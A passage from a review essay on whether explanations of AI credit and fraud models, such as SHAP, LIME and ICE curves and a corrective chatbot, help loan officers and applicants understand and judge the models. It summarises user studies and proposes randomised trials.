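People who saw the explanations began to weigh the characteristics more like the AI did. But they updated their beliefs unevenly, which Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already thinks. A loan officer who believes that young men are bad risks might therefore remember every chart that counts against a young man and discount the others. Her opinion of the next applicant would then be less independent of the model, and more prejudiced, than it appears.

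### Fraud analysts and a change of yardstick

The people in these online studies were not professionals. In a 2024 conference paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on real online purchases from autumn 2019. Reviewing a purchase differs from deciding on a loan, but the analysts' job was similar to that of loan staff. The merchant's model automatically approved low-risk purchases and declined high-risk ones, and the analysts reviewed the rest.

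An earlier study with the same three analysts had found that explanations made them more accurate. In that study half the purchases were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate of fraud, 15%, and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague as they did at work. They also measured the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of the possible revenue:

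$$\text{loss}=\frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, blocked}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of purchase $i$. When an analyst blocks a legitimate customer, $\beta$ is the chance of losing the sale and $\delta$ is the chance of losing the customer for good. $\lambda$ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of this purchase, and $\alpha$ is the cost of letting a fraudulent purchase through as a multiple of its value. Blocking a legitimate $2,000 purchase therefore counts a hundred times as much as blocking a legitimate $20 one.

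The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree models, and TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for these models. Two conditions used sham explanations, which listed either randomly chosen features or useless facts such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Loss | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
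|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With useless facts | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. The analysts' losses were lowest when they had only the score, and random features did about as well as real explanations. Reading explanations also took time. LIME had the best accuracy but the worst loss, so the choice of measure matters a lot. Approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, but would have caught no fraud.

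The study is too small to show that explanations did harm. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so the drop in the share caught, from 49% to 38%, could easily be due to chance. The same analysts worked first with the data, then with the score and finally with the explanations, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. They also saw only the cases in which the model's predictions were least certain.

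Outside finance, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The study suggests that AI may lead to worse decisions when it explains its advice than when it only makes a recommendation.

### Stated trust is a different result

Trust is different from these outcomes, and a bank can measure it much more cheaply with a questionnaire. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies with 818 people who were not machine-learning experts. Participants saw charts of how loan-approval models had treated individual applicants. The charts came from five explanation tools, including SHAP, LIME and one that draws ICE curves. Many of the models were biased.

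People with a better understanding of the charts trusted the biased models less, largely because they noticed the bias. Kaufman and colleagues then redesigned the charts to test whether this relationship was causal. Charts that stated each feature's effect explicitly made people understand the model better, perceive more bias and trust it less. They also helped people detect bias accurately, though the effect was small (0.22 standard deviations). Making the model itself fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations.

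Lower trust was a good sign here because the models were biased. A bank that judged its charts by how much staff trusted the model would have rejected the best ones. It could also raise trust dishonestly by hiding bias. Kaufman and colleagues found that trust rose by 0.19 standard deviations when a different design made the same bias harder to see.

Their comprehension test covered only part of the skill a loan officer needs. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed towards the decision. The questions didn't test whether participants knew what they could not learn from a chart. Participants also didn't decide on any loans themselves, so the studies don't show whether people who distrusted a biased model would have overridden it in the right cases.

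In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) changed the model's predictions, not the explanations. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the borrowers it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each considered 20 loans. For each loan, they said how likely they were to approve it, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their answer. They then learned whether the borrower had repaid and rated their trust in the model.

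Calibration made no apparent difference to the trust people reported. Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, a theory of how people misjudge risk. It assumes that people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, an estimate for people in the US, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The correction reverses this distortion, so when the calibrated model puts the chance of repayment at 79%, people are shown roughly 90%. With this change, participants' decisions followed the model's predictions more closely than with any of the alternatives, including calibration alone, but their stated trust still didn't change.

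People can evidently rely on a model more without saying they trust it more. But closer agreement with a model is an improvement only when the model is right. The correction also displays a number that the bank knows is wrong. A risk manager who took the displayed 90% literally would expect 10 defaults in 100 loans, when the model predicts 21.

### Why the studies disagree

Expertise alone did not ensure that explanations helped staff. The professional fraud analysts gained nothing measurable, and the microloan officers gained only when they also had more facts. It seems to matter more whether staff know something relevant that the model has missed. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this at a Chinese small-business lender. An AI recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half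 an hour and makes the final decision.

For each loan approved in 2024, Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared the profit with what they calculated the AI's terms would have earned. The officers added to profit on average, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. The table converts the reported effects into shares of the amount lent.

| Influence | How the researchers identified it | Change in officers' contribution |
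|---|---|---|
| Soft information, which is hard to turn into data | Officers' notes on business prospects, family support, lawsuits or referrals | +0.2 to +0.5% |
| Conflicts of interest and weak supervision | Same home town as the borrower, remote customer staff, or fewer approvals than colleagues | −0.6 to −1.0% |
| Distrust of the AI, or tiredness | Complex borrowers, requests for data the AI had already used, busy hours, days near holidays | −0.2 to −1.4% |

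The study did not test explanations. Because it covers only approved loans, it also can't show whether officers were right to refuse anyone. The effects are correlations, and an officer may, for example, write a long note because a borrower is promising. Still, if an officer's main advantage is what she learns in the interview, an explanation can't help her much when she has learned nothing new.

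Incentives affect how people use the information they see. In July 2024 the company began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their approved loans, such as how many defaulted. After that, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less damage, but distrust of the AI and tiredness did more damage. In Chan's experiment, tying pay to repayment made people less willing to open an explanation. A bank that rewards staff for low defaults may therefore get more careful interviews but less scrutiny of its model.

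Explanations also make some of the model's errors easier to see than others. Suppose Ben's screen shows an employment gap as the main reason for a refusal, and he knows the applicant was studying. He can see where the model went wrong. Now suppose the model overestimates the risk of everyone who works in seasonal tourism, because its training data included few such people. The chart lists irregular income and a short time in the job, which are ordinary reasons for a refusal. It looks just like the chart for someone the model has judged correctly, so it will probably reassure Ben. The microloan AI's reliance on gaming was the first kind of error, since an officer could see it on the screen and doubt it.

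The FCA's trial with applicants fits this pattern. Most people caught a false entry in the lender's data, but many missed a fault in the model's logic.

### An experiment with loan officers

A bank could settle much of this by randomly assigning each loan officer one of four screens. The first would show only the application, the second would add the model's recommendation, and the third would also add a real explanation. The fourth would replace the real explanation with a sham one, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did. If officers did as well with the sham explanation as with the real one, the benefit would come from slowing down rather than from the reasons given. Half the officers in each explanation group would have to click to see the explanation. Half the officers in all four groups would be paid partly according to whether their loans were repaid.

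The researchers would need to know when the model was wrong, and a default doesn't prove that it was. If a model gives 100 borrowers a 9% risk and the bank approves them all, about nine will default even if the model is perfect. Counting those nine as the model's mistakes would penalise officers for failing to foresee bad luck. One solution is to use old applications with known outcomes and plant errors in the model or its data. The reasons shown to officers would reveal some of these errors, like the employment gap, but not others, like the tourism workers. The researchers should also include correct predictions whose reasons look odd because of an interaction between variables, to find out how often officers override them.

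With old applications, officers can't interview the applicants, so they can't learn anything beyond the model's data. The researchers could supply the missing facts in a short interview note. A second stage would test the best screen on live applications, and the bank would approve a random sample of refusals, as in the proposed trial with applicants.

The researchers would report officers' overrides of the model's wrong and right recommendations separately and combine them using the bank's actual costs. They would also ask officers how much they trusted the model, but would not count a rise in trust as a success.

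To detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong recommendations that officers override, the researchers would need about 355 wrong recommendations per group. If the model is wrong on 10% of applications, that means about 3,550 applications per group. They would need even more in practice because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. For the same reason, having three people review thousands of cases is a weaker test than having a hundred people review a few dozen each.

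## Whether training and design reduce misreading

Loan officers can misread an explanation and override a correct refusal because an interaction between features made the reasons look odd. Applicants can also misread one, for example by basing their plans for the next year on a single bar in a SHAP chart. Banks could try to prevent these mistakes by changing the explanations or by teaching people to read them. The best evidence supports a program that corrects people's wrong conclusions as they form, but nobody has yet shown that the corrections last or improve lending decisions.

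### Correcting a conclusion as it forms

In the interviews on credit card limits, people often kept their misreadings even after a chatbot had given them a suitable explanation for each question. Xuan and colleagues connect this with research on how people learn. People often keep a false belief after reading the correct facts because they don't notice that the two conflict. A refutation text states the false belief, explains why it is wrong and gives a correct alternative. Earlier studies found that this works better than giving only the correct facts or only telling people they are mistaken.

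The Explanation Navigator, the chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built after the interviews, follows the same pattern. If Dana is looking at her ICE curves and types, "Which of these hurt me most?", the program takes four steps.

1. It identifies what she wants to know, which is how much each feature contributed to her result.
2. It checks whether the explanation on her screen can answer that.
3. Because ICE curves can't, it explains why. They show how the prediction responds to a feature, not how much the feature contributed.
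4. It displays a SHAP chart as well, and explains why this chart answers her question.

If the ICE curves had been enough, the program would have skipped the last two steps and answered from the curves. It builds on the chatbot from the interviews, but Xuan and colleagues added written notes on the limits of each method so that the language model doesn't have to infer them.

They tested the program on 316 people recruited online, using the same neural network and credit card story as in the interviews. Each participant saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves, under one of three conditions. Some had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Others, in the "scope disclosure" condition, could also question a restricted chatbot that stopped after the third step. The rest had the full Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

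Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot, answering five questions about each of two new applicants. The explanation contained the answer to four of the ten questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
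|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP, the six it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, the six they could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Each difference between adjacent columns in the table is statistically significant. People using ICE curves recognised an unanswerable question about one time in six without a chatbot and more than half the time with the Navigator.

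Two of the overall SHAP figures do not quite match the others. People with only the SHAP chart got 67.6% of the four answerable questions right and 28.7% of the other six, which makes 44.3% overall, not the reported 49.3%. The same calculation for the Navigator gives 71.6%, not 76.0%. The total gain is about 27 percentage points either way, but scope disclosure alone would account for 17 of them instead of 12.

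People evidently got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The Navigator raised scores on the answerable questions by about 13 points for each type of explanation, and answering "cannot tell" indiscriminately would have lowered them. Overall scores alone can't rule out the more serious worry that the chatbots simply made people suspicious, because someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would have scored 60%, higher than both groups that had only an explanation.

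The restricted chatbot pointed out people's mistakes but did not answer their questions. Xuan and colleagues think that seeing another explanation that does answer the question helps people remember, by contrast, what the first one could not show. People who had scope disclosure with a SHAP chart understood the chart better than people who had only the chart, but rated it as less detailed. A bank that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore remove a caveat that helped customers understand the chart. Satisfaction with the level of detail recovered with the full Navigator.

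### What the Navigator trial leaves open

Participants took the test minutes after using the chatbot, but a refused applicant may need to remember the lesson for months. People with the Navigator also spent an average of 16.2 minutes on the whole study, compared with 10.1 for those with only an explanation, so some of their advantage over that group may come from the extra time. Time can't explain much of their lead over the scope disclosure group, which took 15.7 minutes.

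The trial had no group with a chatbot that supplied a suitable second explanation without correcting the misreading. Xuan and colleagues left it out because such a chatbot had failed in the interviews, but they interviewed only nine people. Most of the effect may still have come from the second explanation, with the correction adding little.

Real applicants might also ask fewer questions, and they would then miss corrections that depend on asking. The rules required ten questions, and people with the Navigator asked 12.1 on average, so few went far beyond the minimum. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions and found that the explanation on screen could not answer 77.5% of them.

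The test barely covered feature interactions. Some participants had to say whether raising a feature would also raise other applicants' scores, which nobody can determine from one person's ICE curve when features interact. But no question involved changing two features at once. The question about how the applicant could reach a score of 50 called for a single change.

Ruth, whose job change and house move partly cancel out, shows how much difference this could make. If she asked the Navigator what her risk would be without the move, it could show her an ICE curve that gives the right answer. But if she then added up the changes from two curves to estimate her risk without either event, she would be badly wrong. The Navigator might not correct her, because Xuan and colleagues treated adding up curves as legitimate.

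The trial did not ask anyone to decide on a loan, and another chatbot experiment suggests that this is a major limitation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out altered applications. Others got them through a chatbot. The chatbot slightly improved people's understanding of the AI and increased their trust in it. But people relied on the AI too much with both the dashboard and the chatbot, and a chatbot powered by a language model made this worse.

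He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to think they understood the AI better than they did. Their chatbot was not designed to correct misreadings, so the Navigator might have a better effect on decisions. It could also have a worse effect, because a credit model may seem more reliable when a fluent program can answer every question about it.

### Pairing explanations in advance

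A lender could try to prevent misreadings without waiting for a question. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose giving people a second explanation chosen to block the wrong conclusions they are likely to draw from the first. The second one should add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without repeating too much. It should also share enough with the first for people to connect the two. A formula expresses the balance:

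$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the explanation people already have and $Y$ is a possible second explanation. $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in $Y$, $I(X;Y)$ is the amount the two share, and $IG(Y,X)$ is the amount $Y$ adds. The aim is to make $IG$ large while keeping some overlap. The paper suggests measuring $H$ with things like an explanation's length and the number of new concepts in it, but does not settle on a method. For now, the formula is more a way to think about the choice than something a bank could calculate.

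One recommendation is to pair a SHAP chart with a counterfactual, partly because a counterfactual accounts for interactions. In the earlier examples, this pairing could have shown Ruth that she needed both events off her record, and Omar that paying off his debt would get him the loan.

The proposal has not been tested with users, so it is unknown whether people would use the pair this way. The interviews are discouraging, because people shown three explanations side by side often picked a favourite and ignored or reinterpreted the others. A counterfactual may also distract people from whatever is shown next to it. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's own information, such as its confidence, less well than people who saw no explanation.

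### Spreadsheets and wider views

An older approach was to show many cases at once and let people look for patterns. Chromik and colleagues put 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet and coloured each cell by its SHAP value, red for features that raised the risk of default and blue for those that lowered it. People could load another 16 requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. The model was a random forest with only seven features.

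Participants then took an eight-question test, with tasks such as estimating the predicted risk for a new request. The 40 people who took part with a moderator got 2.85 right on average, and the 107 who worked alone got 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86. The study had no comparison group without the coloured cells, so it isn't clear that the SHAP values accounted for even this small improvement over guessing.

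People's ratings of their own understanding changed much more than their test scores. Those working alone rated it 4.33 out of 7 after seeing predictions without explanations, 4.75 after using the spreadsheet, and 3.64 after seeing their test results. In the moderated study, having to write down how the model worked was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. People working alone spent less time writing, and their ratings didn't fall significantly at that step. A bank could easily ask its staff to write such a summary before they rely on a chart, though the study doesn't show that this improved anyone's predictions.

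A later version, in Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap*, came closer to showing interactions between features. It added a box plot for each feature value to show how much its SHAP value varied between applicants. A wide box means that the same feature value affects the prediction differently for different applicants, which happens when features interact. Orange warnings marked very unusual values, and when a user hovered over one, the display highlighted other features that might be involved. Short texts explained each element.

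Sixteen people with graduate degrees tried it. Six predicted the model's output less accurately than random guessing would, while another six did well and felt they understood which features mattered. Some found the interactions overwhelming, and one guessed that there were so many "intersecting correlations" that it was "hard to read for a non-numbers person." The test was also fairly easy. Chromik chose cases with at most two unusual SHAP values, so it mainly measured whether people understood the model's typical behaviour.

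*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports mixed findings on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. It also cites a study suggesting that people form a more accurate picture of a model if they see a general explanation before detailed ones of single cases. The order of a bank's explanations may therefore matter as much as which ones it offers.

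### Choosing features that people understand

People can't learn much from an explanation if they don't understand the features it names. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, suggest addressing this problem before training the model. They asked 54 people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. For each model, they took the ten features that predicted best and kept the five that people understood best.

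Choosing understandable features reduced accuracy in three of four models, by at most 1.5 percentage points, compared with keeping the five best predictors regardless of how understandable they were. Hearing in the left ear was rated the least understandable medical feature, probably because people didn't know the measurement scale. A feature described in familiar words can apparently still be hard to understand if the reader can't tell what a high or low number means.

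That study did not test its explanations on readers, but a follow-up did. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), 59 people rated explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Those built on understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the two versions side by side and picked the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data, clearly more than chance.

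This time accuracy hardly changed. On the medical data, the larger drop came from using only five features. Balanced accuracy, which gives smokers and non-smokers equal weight, was about 83% with all 24 features and 75 to 76% with either set of five. The phone data showed no such drop.

Rossberg and colleagues measured which explanation people preferred, but not whether they drew correct conclusions from it. Neither dataset was about credit, though the idea would suit credit models with features like "MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M", the code that the Duke team's tool gave as the main reason for an applicant's result. It would do little to help people understand interactions between features. Ruth, for example, misread her chart even though changing jobs and moving house are familiar events.

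### Telling people that the model has limits

A warning is easier to add than a new chart or a new model. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested one on 418 UK adults who judged an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Everyone read an introduction to the system. One group saw no examples, and three groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and was also warned that rotating or blurring a photograph slightly could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how likely it was to be accurate.

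People who saw the warning rated individual predictions differently from the group without examples, but their general trust in the system did not change once the analysis adjusted for their initial trust. Ventura and colleagues compared people's case-by-case trust with six measures of the AI's performance, and the warning made a significant difference on three of them. The examples alone, whether good or bad, made no reliable difference. Over the 15 cases, people did not get better at matching their trust to the AI's performance.

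The 15 cases a person happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. If this holds for loan staff, reading a paragraph about the model's weaknesses on their first day will probably influence them less than the applications they see afterwards. The study measured only ratings and did not require participants to follow or reject the AI's advice.

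### Lessons for the people who read explanations

No published trial seems to have taught loan officers, model validators or anyone else to read feature interactions in a credit model. Research on training deals mostly with whether people follow an AI too readily, and its results conflict.

The most encouraging result comes from *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022). According to He and colleagues, a tutorial that revealed the AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. But a tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which used tasks unrelated to credit, had no overall effect on how well people relied on an AI. It improved reliance among people who had overestimated their own ability and worsened it among those who had underestimated it. Giving all of a bank's officers the same course could therefore help some and harm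 others, and an average would hide both effects.

General lessons about AI have had similarly mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 study titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. People can also understand AI in general without knowing that a SHAP value of 1 can conceal an effect of 10 and an interaction of −18.

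People also have to apply what they learn. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed a machine's wrong advice even though they could usually do the task correctly without it. They had information showing that the machine's confidence was very low, and they had the expertise to understand it. A loan officer could likewise pass a test on SHAP and still accept its charts without question.

Worked examples look like a better way to teach interactions than general lessons, but the evidence comes from text.

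*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials for spotting deceptive writing. People found the tutorials useful, but some could not see why the highlighted words were signs of deception.

*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examined how to explain a feature that seems to affect a model's prediction in the wrong direction. A model treated the word "problems" as a sign of a positive review, perhaps because of phrases like "no problems". Without help, people correctly judged whether the model should count the word as evidence only 25% of the time. Examples helped them think of valid cases where the word would be a good sign. Examples shown with information about the feature's distribution helped significantly only if they were grouped by pattern.

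A credit lesson could use the same approach. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated data, a long credit history counted against an applicant with high card use. An officer would probably understand this pattern sooner from two groups of applicants, one with high card use and one with low, than from a mixed list of 20.

The user study for *FINCH* comes closest to teaching interactions directly. With some help, all the machine-learning specialists in it learned to read how the display changed as they added features one at a time. They still struggled with the part that showed the interaction itself, yet they agreed that the tool gave an easily interpretable summary. The study did not test whether practice with feedback would have helped them understand it better.

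### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they reduce misreading. Evidence counts for more if it comes from a randomised comparison, from a test of comprehension rather than a rating, or from a credit task rather than a task in another field.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Credit task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the misreading and supply a suitable explanation | Large gains on a comprehension test | Yes |
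| 2 | Correct the misreading only | Smaller gains in the same trial | Yes |
| 3 | Group worked examples by pattern | Better understanding of one odd feature | No |
| 4 | Give short lessons on AI and its limits | Conflicting effects on reliance | Mostly no |
| 5 | Warn people about a model's limits | Small, inconsistent effects on trust | No |
| 6 | Choose features people understand | Preferred side by side, but not rated higher | No |
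| 7 | Show many SHAP values in a spreadsheet | Slightly better than guessing, with no comparison group | Yes |
| 8 | Pair explanations in advance | No user test | No |

The evidence is much stronger for the second-ranked remedy than for the third, and the order from third place down is debatable. A low rank means only that the evidence is weak. Pairing a SHAP chart with a counterfactual, for example, could still turn out to work very well.

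The trial doesn't directly support turning the second remedy into a standard disclaimer on every letter a lender sends. People in the scope disclosure group got each correction in reply to a question they had just asked, so they could see what it was correcting. The group with only an explanation had a printed note about what the explanation communicates, and still missed most of the unanswerable questions.

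### A trial of lasting understanding

A better trial would teach people about interactions, test them again after a month and see what they decide. It could randomly assign borrowers to four groups, each with 20 minutes to spend:

- a SHAP chart and a general article about credit scoring
- a chatbot that supplies a suitable explanation but corrects nothing
- the Navigator, extended to cover changes to several features at once
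- a lesson with worked examples and feedback

Equal time and the plain chatbot would each remove one doubt about the earlier trial. In the lesson, learners would see Ruth's chart, estimate her risk without the move and then learn that the model predicts 20%. Next they would see an identical chart from the twin model, which has no interaction and predicts 11%. They would also practise on cases like Omar's, so that they didn't just learn to expect the opposite of what a chart suggests.

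Everyone would take one test straight away and a different one a month later. In both, they would work without help and with features they had not seen before. They would predict an applicant's risk after one feature was removed, then after both were, and say whether another applicant would see the same change. "Cannot tell" would be the right answer to half the questions, so anyone who always chose it would score only 50%.

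The test could borrow a question from *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust in Healthcare* (2024), which asked people what the percentage beside a feature meant. One answer option was the change in predicted risk if that feature returned to its baseline value, which is how Ruth read her chart. Another was the feature's importance based on different combinations of the other features, which is much closer to what SHAP calculates.

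To measure decisions, the researchers would ask borrowers to choose a plan for each of several refused applicants, such as paying off a debt now or waiting until two events drop off the record. Borrowers would earn a bonus for each plan that led the model to approve the applicant. Those who understood interactions only well enough to pass a quiz would earn little.

Suppose 30% of the first group choose the right plan, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45% in any of the other three groups. They would need about 213 people per group, allowing for the three comparisons. If a quarter of participants did not return after a month, the researchers would have to recruit about 285 per group, or 1,140 in all.

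Few banks could find that many loan officers, so a second stage would compare only the most successful remedy with the general article. As in the proposed experiment with loan officers, participants would review old applications, some with planted errors and some with correct predictions whose reasons looked odd because of an interaction. The training would have worked if, a month later, officers overrode fewer of these correct predictions without missing more of the planted errors. If they overrode fewer predictions of both kinds, the training would only have taught them to trust the model more.
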